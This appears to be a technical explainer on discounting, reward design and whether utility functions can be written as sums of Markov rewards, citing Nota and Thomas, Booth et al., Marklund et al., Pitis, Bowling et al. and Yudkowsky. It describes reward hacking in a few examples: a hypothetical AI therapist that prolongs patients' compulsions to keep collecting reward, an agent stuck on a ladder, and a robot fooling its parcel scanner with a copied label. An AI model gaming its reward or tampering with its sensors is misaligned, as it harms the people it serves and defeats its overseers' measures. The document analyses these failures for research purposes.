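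Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour to learn from. On average, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99 at every dataset size they tried. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the planner, came close to the best fixed value at each size.

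These were small artificial problems, and a short horizon is a disadvantage when a task requires patience. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that plans for reward alone with one that also values information. On two tasks that require several observations before acting, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on one task and 22 points higher on the other. The lower discount factor had hidden the benefit of making more than a few observations. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a problem may need a high γ only because of a few of its states, so a discount factor that varies by state might work better than any constant one.

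### The discount that policy-gradient code leaves out

Many training programs use a policy-gradient method. The policy depends on adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and after each batch of trial runs the program moves them in the direction that should raise the expected return fastest. This direction is the gradient. For the discounted return it is the average over runs of

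Σ γ^t × ψ_t × Q_t,

where ψ_t is the change to the weights that makes the action at step t more likely, and Q_t is the discounted return expected from that step onwards. The discount enters twice. Inside Q_t, it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action. The outer γ^t reduces the weight of the action itself, because an action at step t can only affect rewards that are at least t steps from the start.

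With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 has an outer weight of 0.007. A program that followed the formula would learn almost nothing about how to behave late in a run. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that most modern policy-gradient methods therefore ignore the outer weight to improve stability and reduce variance. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library, left it out. Only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission, and two made false claims about which gradient their method followed.

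Nota and Thomas proved that the shortened formula is not, in general, the gradient of any objective. Their example amounts to a robot that must enter a depot, with probability p, and then pick up a parcel, with probability q, to earn a reward of 1. The shortened formula gives γq as the rate at which the objective rises with p, and p as the rate at which it rises with q. For any smooth function of p and q, the first rate must change with q as fast as the second changes with p. Here those rates of change are γ and 1, so no such function exists unless γ = 1, in which case the objective is pq, the probability of getting the parcel.

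This may usually do little damage, but Nota and Thomas built an example where it leads to the worst possible policy. An agent with γ = 0 must choose between actions A and B with the same probabilities in every state. Action A earns 1 at the first step and −2 at the second, and choosing it at the second step brings 100 at the third. Action B earns −1, then 2, then −100. Always choosing A totals 99, and always choosing B totals −99. A is also better if only the first reward counts. But without the outer discount, the second step counts as much as the first. B's immediate reward is 4 higher than A's at the second step, while A's is only 2 higher than B's at the first. Q_t excludes the third-step reward because γ = 0, so training drives the agent towards B, the worst choice with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas say that long tasks allow similar examples with γ = 0.99 or higher.

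In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas clarified that the theorem covers only the plain update, averaged over fresh runs of the current policy. PPO, the best-known of the eight algorithms, takes steps to increase a temporary objective computed from a fixed batch of data, and the theorem does not rule out that each step follows a gradient. Methods without the outer factor have worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why.

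Part of the answer may be that the shortened update stays close to the undiscounted gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that the gap between them is at most proportional to 1 − γ. In the depot example, the undiscounted objective pq increases at rate q as p increases, while the shortened formula gives γq, which is 1% too low at γ = 0.99. On this reading, the programs roughly optimize the total reward and use γ to reduce noise. Finding γ = 0.99 in the code doesn't show that the trained system discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step.

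### One score for a whole answer

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used no discounting (γ = 1) when they trained language models of up to 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning questions. They remark that researchers typically consider this choice suboptimal in traditional reinforcement learning. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps.

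Discounting can make training favour a short answer over a longer, more accurate one. Suppose a model can answer in 500 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or reason for 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. With γ = 1, the expected discounted rewards are 0.6 and 0.9. With γ = 0.999, they are 0.36 and 0.12, so training would favour the short answer. It would favour the longer one only if γ were above about 0.9997. A developer who wanted brief answers could use this effect. But Hu and colleagues wanted the model to reason at length where that helped, and the average length of its responses grew during training along with its accuracy.

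Their algorithm, a version of PPO, has a second setting that people easily mistake for a discount. The program also trains a network V to predict the final score from the text so far. It then credits each token with

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

Each δ is the amount by which the prediction improved after one token. λ (lambda), a number from 0 to 1, determines how much credit earlier tokens get for each improvement. At λ = 0.95, a token gets only 0.6% of the credit for an improvement that comes 100 tokens later. Unlike γ, which changes the objective, λ changes only how the learner estimates each token's effect, so it would not affect which policy is best if the predictions were accurate.

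Hu and colleagues set λ to 1 as well. All the intermediate predictions then cancel, which leaves A_t = final score − V(s_t). If the network predicts a 40% chance of success before some token, that token gets a credit of 0.6 when the answer turns out right and −0.4 when it turns out wrong.

The 32-billion-parameter model beat a DeepSeek model trained from the same starting point on three benchmarks, and it needed only a tenth as many training steps. This shows that large-scale training can succeed without any discount. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the discount factor, because DeepSeek used a different algorithm, GRPO, and a reward that also covered formatting. One openly documented recipe also doesn't establish which settings other developers use, particularly for agents that work on a task for hours and could receive rewards along the way.

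For such a model, the return is a utility function over complete answers, with a value of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. Because γ = 1, it does not have the preference for earlier rewards that people associate with reinforcement learning. But the objective does not extend beyond the answer, since nothing that happens after the answer ends affects the score. The score also depends on the text of the answer rather than the state of the world.

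### Scoring single steps when the algorithm adds them up

A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is simple to write, but a learner that seldom succeeds gets little guidance from it. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, and they usually choose the amounts by experiment. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

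To see how reward design goes wrong, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. More than half of the participants were doctoral students. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can't eat while it is thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose the algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. All of them could have chosen the correct rewards, which are 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 whenever it is, and any of the algorithms could learn from these.

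All but one of the participants added something to this. In the end, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. The researchers computed the best policy for each person's rewards and discount factor, so poor training could not explain the failures.

The transcripts suggest why. Most participants (83%) set each state's reward according to how good they thought the state was, while only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds the rewards up. One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best (1), followed by being hungry but not thirsty (0.3), thirsty but not hungry (−0.35), and both (−1). The ranking is sensible, but using these numbers as rewards makes the agent stand at the water and drink for ever.

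For a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids, and thirst returns only after ten steps of eating. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food and 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. That totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If the agent stays at the water, it earns between 0.17 and 0.3 per step, depending on whether it can become thirsty while drinking. By the true measure, the round trip scores 10 and staying scores 0.

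Rewards that work with one discount factor may also fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how well the agents performed the task during training. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. One function that did well at γ = 0.8 did very badly at γ = 0.99. The scores covered all of training, so they reflect how quickly agents learned as well as what they learned. Booth and colleagues concluded that designers should write two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn it, much as Jiang and colleagues had separated two discount factors. Booth and colleagues studied a single toy task, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often professional projects go wrong. But real tasks have more than four numbers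 to get right, and there is seldom a known correct answer to check them against.

### Means rewarded as ends

The participant whose agent kept drinking had rewarded quenching thirst, a means to the goal, as if it were part of the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) showed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a very small reward for a means can produce the worst possible behaviour.

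In their example, an agent moves between three states. In the common state it earns 0, and at each step it can try to leave, succeeding with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where it earns −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where it earns a large reward M and returns to the common state. The agent is judged by its average reward per step, without discounting.

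Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the designer's reward function is to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true rewards, the lowest possible average. Any reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state has the same effect, so an error of 2 is enough to cause this, even though rewards go up to 100.

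Perhaps surprisingly, the agent goes for the goal when the discount factor is lower. In the intermediate state with γ = 0.9, staying is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 and moving on is worth about 102, mostly from the reward of 100 at the next step, so the agent moves on. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 500 and moving on about 203, so the agent stays. A designer who tested the agent at 0.9 and then raised γ to 0.99 to make it more far-sighted would stop it from going for the goal.

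The failure depends on the goal being hard to revisit. If the agent could always leave the common state in one step, a round would take three steps and score 35 per step under the faulty rewards, and the agent would keep moving. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for this example, but they expect similar failures wherever high rewards are rare and some state on the way to them is easy to occupy. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets a reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no more rewards, so the therapist gets the most reward by prompting short abstentions indefinitely.

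Rewards learned from human judgements can have this flaw without anyone intending it. The method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017 fits rewards on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. But people also care about the prospects from the state where a clip ends. If two one-step clips start in the same state and end in different ones, and people choose the ending with the better prospects, the method attributes the whole preference to reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learned reward of a state equals its long-run value, plus a constant. In the example above, with the common state at 0, the intermediate state would get 97 and the goal 99, when the true rewards are −1 and 100. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure.

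Something like this happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from people, and the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward rises as the agent climbs.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. An agent that enters a promising state gains the bonus and loses it on leaving. In the undiscounted example, staying put adds Φ − Φ = 0 per step, so the agent gains nothing extra by waiting in the intermediate state. However, the designer has to know which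 part of the reward is a bonus for progress, and a reward function fitted to people's choices doesn't separate that part from the rest.

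## When a utility function can be written as a sum of rewards

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. He claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues point out that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

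Sutton's wording does not specify what the reward may depend on. If it may depend on everything that has happened so far, every utility function over finite histories can be written as a sum of rewards. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express fewer goals. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups worked out which goals it can express.

### Paying for each change in utility

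Take an agent whose preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that some function u gives every finite history a utility, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. Write h for the history so far and h·t for the same history with one more step, t, at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for that step as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

the amount by which the step changed the agent's utility.

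For example, a robot delivers the three parts of a machine. One part is worth 1 as a spare, two are worth 2 in total, and the complete machine is worth 10.

| | Utility of the history so far | Reward for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | |
| First part arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Second part arrives | 2 | 1 |
| Third part arrives | 10 | 8 |

The rewards add up to (1 − 0) + (2 − 1) + (10 − 2) = 10. Each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the utility of the complete history remains. This works for any u and any finite number of steps, so an agent that maximises the expected total of these rewards also maximises expected utility.

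The third delivery earns 8 only because the first two parts arrived. If the robot had lost the second part, the same delivery would have earned 1, so the robot's latest step isn't enough to determine the reward. As with the ten-part machine, adding a count of the delivered parts to the state would be enough. But if the customer wants the robot never to use the same street twice, the state has to include every street it has used so far. In general, the reward depends on the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

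Discounting does not prevent a utility function from being written as a sum of rewards. If the agent discounts the reward at step n by γⁿ, the designer can divide that reward by γⁿ to cancel the discount. With γ = 0.9, the reward for a change in utility at step 100 is then about 37,600 times the size of the change.

### Finite and endless histories

In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong first considered an agent that knows how many steps it has. Turning rewards into a utility function is easy, because each possible world contains the agent's history, and the world's utility can be the total reward along that history. To turn a utility function into rewards, the designer picks any default policy and sets each step's reward to the change in expected utility, assuming that the agent will follow the default policy from then on. These rewards add up to the final expected utility minus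 the initial one. The choice of default policy doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't change the initial expected utility and has no decisions left by the last step. Many other reward functions would also work, since the designer can add a reward at one step and subtract it at a later one.

If the history has no end, a bounded reward function with discounting still gives a bounded utility function, namely the discounted return. The converse fails, partly because a bounded utility function may need unbounded rewards. Suppose the agent gains 1/n² utility whenever it chooses a certain action at step n. Its total utility never exceeds 1.65. But with γ = 0.9, the discount factor 0.9ⁿ shrinks faster than 1/n², so the reward for that action has to grow without bound. It is about 3.8 at step 100 and about 35,000 at step 200.

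Armstrong also gave an example in which his conversion fails completely. An agent chooses between two actions at every step. Its utility is 1 if it always chooses the first action, and 0 otherwise. The default policy is to choose the second action every time. Whatever the agent has done so far, its expected utility under this default is 0. Because this expected utility never changes, every reward is 0. An agent that maximises these rewards is therefore indifferent between all policies, even though always choosing the first action has a utility of 1.

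This objection applies to one way of constructing the rewards, and a better default policy avoids it. If the default is to choose the first action, expected utility stays at 1 until the agent first chooses the second action, and then drops to 0. The reward is therefore −1 the first time the agent chooses the second action and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the rewards sum to U − 1, which represents the same preferences as U. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for first choosing the second action at step n has to be 1/0.9ⁿ, which grows without limit. No bounded reward function with a fixed γ below 1 can represent these preferences, because events after a distant enough step barely affect the return, while first choosing the second action at step one million still lowers U from 1 to 0.

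Some bounded utility functions have no matching reward function, even with unbounded rewards. One example is the utility function that equals 1 if the agent chooses the second action infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there were rewards whose running total converged to this utility along every infinite history. If the agent keeps choosing the first action, the total must eventually come close to 0. If it then keeps choosing the second, the total must come close to 1. An agent that switches actions each time the total gets close to 0 or 1 in this way chooses the second action infinitely often, so its utility is 1, but the running total keeps swinging between 0 and 1 and never converges.

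The two kinds of agent choose the same policies only if they calculate expected values exactly, which requires perfect probability estimates. Armstrong therefore claimed the equivalence only for logically omniscient agents, which know everything that follows from what they know. He thought that in practice a utility function is most useful to a designer who knows which outcomes are ideal, and a reward function to one who knows which local moves are good.

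### Koopmans's stationarity condition

A Markov reward assigns a step the same number whatever came before it, so it can only represent preferences about the future that don't depend on the past. Koopmans stated a condition of this kind in 1960, for a person who compares endless streams of consumption without any uncertainty. If two streams begin with the same first period, then removing that period and moving everything else forward must not change which stream the person prefers. In its textbook form, this stationarity condition is

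(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (x₀, y₁, y₂, …) if and only if (x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (y₁, y₂, …),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Someone who will eat soup today in any case, and would rather have fish tomorrow and rice the day after than the reverse, would also rather have fish today and rice tomorrow.

To get a discounted sum, Koopmans also needed technical conditions such as continuity, and a stronger assumption that what happens in one period never affects the trade-offs between other periods. Fix the first period at x₀, and let F(rest) be the utility of x₀ followed by the rest of the stream. By stationarity, F ranks the possible continuations in the same order as the original utility function U. Under the independence assumption, the sizes of utility differences mean something as well as their order, so F and U can differ only by a positive factor and a constant:

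U(x₀, rest) = u(x₀) + β × U(rest).

The constant u(x₀) is the value of the first period, and β is the same for every x₀ because periods don't interact. Applying the equation repeatedly gives u(x₀) + βu(x₁) + β²u(x₂) + …, which is the discounted return in different notation.

Pitis credits Koopmans with the first axiomatic account of discounted utility. He observes that most later accounts assume that outcomes are certain, and that they were designed for income and consumption, not for an agent whose actions change what it can do next.

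### A cliff walk that no fixed discount factor fits

Pitis therefore applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to gambles over prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. He added three conditions. The agent is indifferent between policies that differ only in actions it will never get to take. It ranks later policies the same way before and after the action that leads to them. And a policy's value depends less and less on what the agent would do in the far future, eventually not at all. From these he derived

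U(s, a then π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, π)],

where s′ is the next state and π is the policy the agent follows after action a. This is Koopmans's equation with one change. The factor Γ can depend on the state and the action, because nothing in the conditions makes it the same for every first step.

In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table gives the value of waiting on a path for some number of steps and then going down to the low path as fast as possible.

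| Steps before starting down | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Never goes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the high path | 70 | 60 | 55 | 52.5 | 50 |
| From the middle path | 80 | 70 | 61.25 | 53.6 | 0 |

The example specifies the values for zero steps, one step and never going down. Pitis calculated the other values from one set of rewards and factors that fits those. The numbers don't look irrational. Delay lowers the value on either path, but the loss soon levels off on the high path and continues on the middle one.

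These values can't be reproduced with one reward per action and a discount factor γ below 1. Take γ = 0.9. Waiting a step on the high path lowers a prospect's value from 70 to 60, so the reward for waiting must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. On the middle path, the same calculation gives 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −3/0.1 = −30, and staying on the middle path forever is worth −2/0.1 = −20. The intended values were 50 and 0, so the model reverses the order. For any γ below 1, the middle path comes out exactly 10 ahead.

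Letting the discount factor vary solves the problem. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 give 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for waiting a single step and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 for staying forever. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 give 70 for waiting a single step and 0 for staying forever.

The discount factor can exceed 1 as long as the future is discounted in the long run. In Pitis's example, an agent on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle path, from which it goes straight to the low one. With a factor of 1.2, its utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. An agent that never tripped would collect an infinite total, but this has probability zero.

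The reversal affects only suboptimal plans. Pitis proved that for any γ below 1, there is a reward function under which the truly optimal policy is still optimal and has the right value. In the example, the best plan from the high path is to go down at once, and both models value it at 70. Pitis still considers the reversal potentially serious, because an agent may never find the optimal policy. A walker that had not discovered how to get from the middle path to the low one might lose 50 by leaving the high path for the middle one.

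### One more axiom

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, placed their conditions on preferences between histories. They called the main one memorylessness. If a history τ ends in some state, and L and M are gambles over what happens from that state on, then

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

The agent can ignore how it got to the state when it compares what might come next. Together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, this is equivalent to a utility function of the form

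u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ),

where t is now the first step and τ is everything after it. Each step has a reward, r(t), and a positive multiplier, m(t), that applies to all later rewards. The saving is enormous. If any of ten possible steps can come at each point, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and a general utility function needs a number for every one of them. A memoryless one needs 20 numbers in all.

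Under a stronger condition, called additivity, every multiplier equals 1 and utility is a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness is stronger still and requires that preferences depend only on where a history starts and ends. The utility of a history is then Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) for some function Φ. The robot that cares only about how many parcels have reached their destinations in the final state has path-oblivious preferences. This pure case of "utility over world states" is also the easiest to turn into Markov rewards, since the designer can reward each step with Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) and leave out discounting. Difficulties arise with goals that depend on what happened along the way.

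Bowling and colleagues dropped the assumption that the environment is Markov and looked for a single condition that would cover discounted, undiscounted and average reward. Their idea is that putting the same step t in front of two futures, A and B, should shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which may depend on t:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences can't mention u, so they stated the condition with gambles. Their temporal γ-indifference axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two of them:

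- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

When γ(t) = 1, both probabilities are one half. If a fair coin decides between A and B, the agent is indifferent to which one starts with the extra step, even if A is much better. Suppose A delivers ten parcels, B delivers one, and t is a step of waiting that earns nothing. With a fair coin, an agent with γ = 0.9 prefers to delay the single parcel, because that gamble is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 10 = 5.45, while delaying the ten parcels is worth ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5. The agent is indifferent if the delayed delivery has a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53%, in each gamble, which makes both worth 5.21.

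The main theorem follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Writing out the expected utilities of the two gambles and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

where r(t) is the utility of the step on its own. The same algebra in reverse shows that any such utility function satisfies the axiom. So an agent's preferences meet this axiom and von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions if and only if a Markov reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step represent them. Bowling and colleagues also proved that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any number from 0 upwards, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. They restrict it to at most 1, which excludes Pitis's tripping walker.

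On this account, preferences determine the discount factor, so an engineer who wants to express a given goal cannot choose it freely. If one delivery is worth 1 to a customer and two in a row are worth 1.9, then γ for that step is 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds every reward and discount factor by comparing gambles over single steps and steps done twice. The ordinary discounted return also requires preferences that give the same γ at every step. The theorem does not cover discount rates that change with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting.

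Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run forever by preferring one to another if, from some step onward, its expected total is at least as high. With γ = 1, this rule ranks policies the same way as average reward whenever their averages differ, and it can often break a tie when they don't. For instance, a manager who runs worn bus engines for a million periods before starting to replace them has the same average reward as one who replaces them from the start, but a total that never catches up.

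### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, where any direction is acceptable.

A version of their smallest example uses the robot that shuttles between an east and a west depot, each with a left and a right loading bay. This time the robot can tell the depots apart. Its task is to use the left bay at one depot and the right bay at the other, and either arrangement will do. Write G(left, right) for the return from using the left bay in the east and the right bay in the west. The robot visits the depots in turn whatever it does, so each depot contributes its own separate amount to the return, and

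G(left, right) + G(right, left) = G(left, left) + G(right, right).

Both sides contain the same four amounts, so they are equal for any rewards and any discount factor. If the two acceptable policies each had a higher return than the two unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. The preference violates temporal γ-indifference because the better bay in the west depends on what the robot did in the east. Adding the last bay used to the state solves the problem, because the robot can then receive a reward of 1 whenever it picks the other bay.

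Abel and colleagues also describe a task in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in how it acts in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate these policies because they produce identical histories. Pitis rules out preferences between such policies from the start, as do Bowling and colleagues.

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each condition, for small environments that typically had four states and three actions. For each set, they used an efficient algorithm to find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. In almost every condition some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the proportion rose when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Because the tasks were random and the environments tiny, these proportions don't show how many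 of the tasks that engineers set are inexpressible. A theorem in the same paper may matter more to engineers. It shows that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that the problem disappears if a task is defined as a single desired policy. Any policy that picks a definite action in each state becomes optimal if the designer rewards only those actions. They prefer a stricter test, in which the rewards must rank all policies correctly. Their reason is similar to Pitis's. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the rewards also need to rank the mediocre ones correctly. By this test, Markov rewards can't express most of the tasks they examined, though a utility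 function would do better on only some of those tasks.

Risk aversion is one of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A utility function over histories can express this preference, for instance by taking the square root of the total reward. The sure 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward gives the same ranking as a curved function of the return like this one. If the state includes the running total, however, the designer can reward the change in its square root, so that the first unit earns 1 and the fifth earns 0.24.

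Utility functions have no advantage over rewards for some ways of combining multiple objectives, because neither can represent them. Suppose a designer wants a robot to serve two customers and scores each policy by the lower of their expected numbers of parcels. Delivering ten parcels to the first customer scores 0, and so does delivering ten to the second. Tossing a coin between these plans gives each customer five parcels on average and scores 5. The independence condition forbids preferring a mixture of two equally good gambles to either one, so no utility function over histories can represent this preference. Skalse and Abate show that several objectives reduce to one Markov reward only if the designer combines them as a weighted sum. Bowling and colleagues find that constrained objectives, such as maximising deliveries while keeping the expected number of accidents below a limit, can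 also violate independence.

A designer may also want safety to take absolute priority, so that deliveries matter only when options are equally safe. This violates continuity, since no number of parcels compensates for the slightest extra risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends the theory to such cases by dropping continuity and keeping completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness. It proves that preferences then correspond to a list of rewards at each step, with a matrix replacing the discount factor. The agent compares the first items on the list, and turns to the next only if those are equal.

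Skalse and Abate's most unusual examples are "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One is that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. Two robots in different buildings might drive the same route and see the same things, but the doors lock behind the second robot and not the first. Only the first has followed the instruction, though neither has tried to go back. A designer who knows the building can penalise entering rooms that have no way out, but the same penalties would be wrong in a building with different locks. A utility function over worlds can express this instruction because the state of the locks is part of the world.

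### Which differences are only notation

If an agent acts for a fixed number of steps and has a complete record of its history, a utility function and a reward function can express the same preferences. The agent behaves the same way whether it receives its score step by step or all at once. Discounting doesn't change its behavior either, as long as the rewards can grow over time to offset the discount.

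Restricting rewards to the latest step excludes some goals, but which ones depends on what the designer puts in the state. The depot robot's state must record one loading bay, and the risk-averse robot's state must record a running total. Even the cliff walker's goal can be expressed with γ = 0.9 if its state includes how many steps it has spent on its current path. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) says the questions to ask about a notation include which goals it can express and how well it suits existing methods. Markov rewards work with dynamic programming and the many algorithms built on it. If the designer also requires bounded rewards and a fixed γ below 1, no addition to the state can express Armstrong's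 goal of never choosing the second action.

The difference between scoring the world and scoring observations is the hardest to remove. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if a parcel has arrived, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it has. A scanner beeps every time a parcel arrives and 10% of the time when one doesn't. After a beep, the chance that the parcel arrived is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, so by Armstrong's conversion the beep earns a reward of 0.41. If the robot set off the scanner itself by holding up a copied label, the beep is not evidence of an arrival, so the chance stays at 50% and the reward is 0. The converted reward function therefore gives the robot no reason to fool its scanner, as with the model-based agents that Hibbard proposed. But this works only because the reward takes the robot's own actions into account and is calculated from correct probabilities. If a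 programmer instead gives a reward of 0.41 for every beep, that is a Markov reward based on observations, and a robot that maximises it will hold up the label.

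## Whether coherent behaviour implies a utility function

Every conversion between utility and reward starts with an agent whose preferences already meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Coherence arguments are the main reason people have given for expecting capable AI systems to meet them. Proponents argue that an agent that breaks one of the conditions can give away something it values for nothing, and that a capable agent would avoid this. Omohundro used one version of the argument in 2007. Critics have since disputed whether any theorem proves that capable agents will meet the conditions, and whether that conclusion, if true, would help much in predicting a machine's behaviour.

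### A slice of pizza and a fee

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person has a mushroom slice and $1.00, and will pay one cent for any swap to a topping they like better.

| Swap | Slice afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | mushroom | $1.00 |
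| Mushroom for pineapple | pineapple | $0.99 |
| Pineapple for onion | onion | $0.98 |
| Onion for mushroom | mushroom | $0.97 |

The person now has the original slice again but three cents less. After 33 rounds they have one cent left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. In Yudkowsky's version, only the first swap costs money, which is enough to cause a loss.

An agent with a utility function u is safe from this pump. It pays for a swap only if the swap raises its utility, and the changes around the circle add up to

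[u(pineapple) − u(mushroom)] + [u(onion) − u(pineapple)] + [u(mushroom) − u(onion)] = 0.

They can't all be positive, so the agent turns down at least one of the swaps.

Yudkowsky describes the circular trades as a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, in this case keeping the slice and the money, is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Inconsistent exchange rates can cause the same kind of loss. Alice starts with 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less.

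The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life but declines a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives for a tenth of the money by buying the machine instead. To avoid such mistakes, he has to act as if each life had a consistent price, even if he has no price in mind, apart from complications with options too large for his budget.

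Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in a similar way. Yudkowsky considers someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. This person would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost up to $1.30 and always pay $1.

Yudkowsky claimed that a system much more capable than humans will look to them like an expected-utility maximiser, because they will not be able to predict its mistakes. If a human can foresee that a system will go round in circles, the mistake is easy to detect, and strong enough optimisation should already have removed it. He did not claim that any machine would be perfectly coherent, since coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems.

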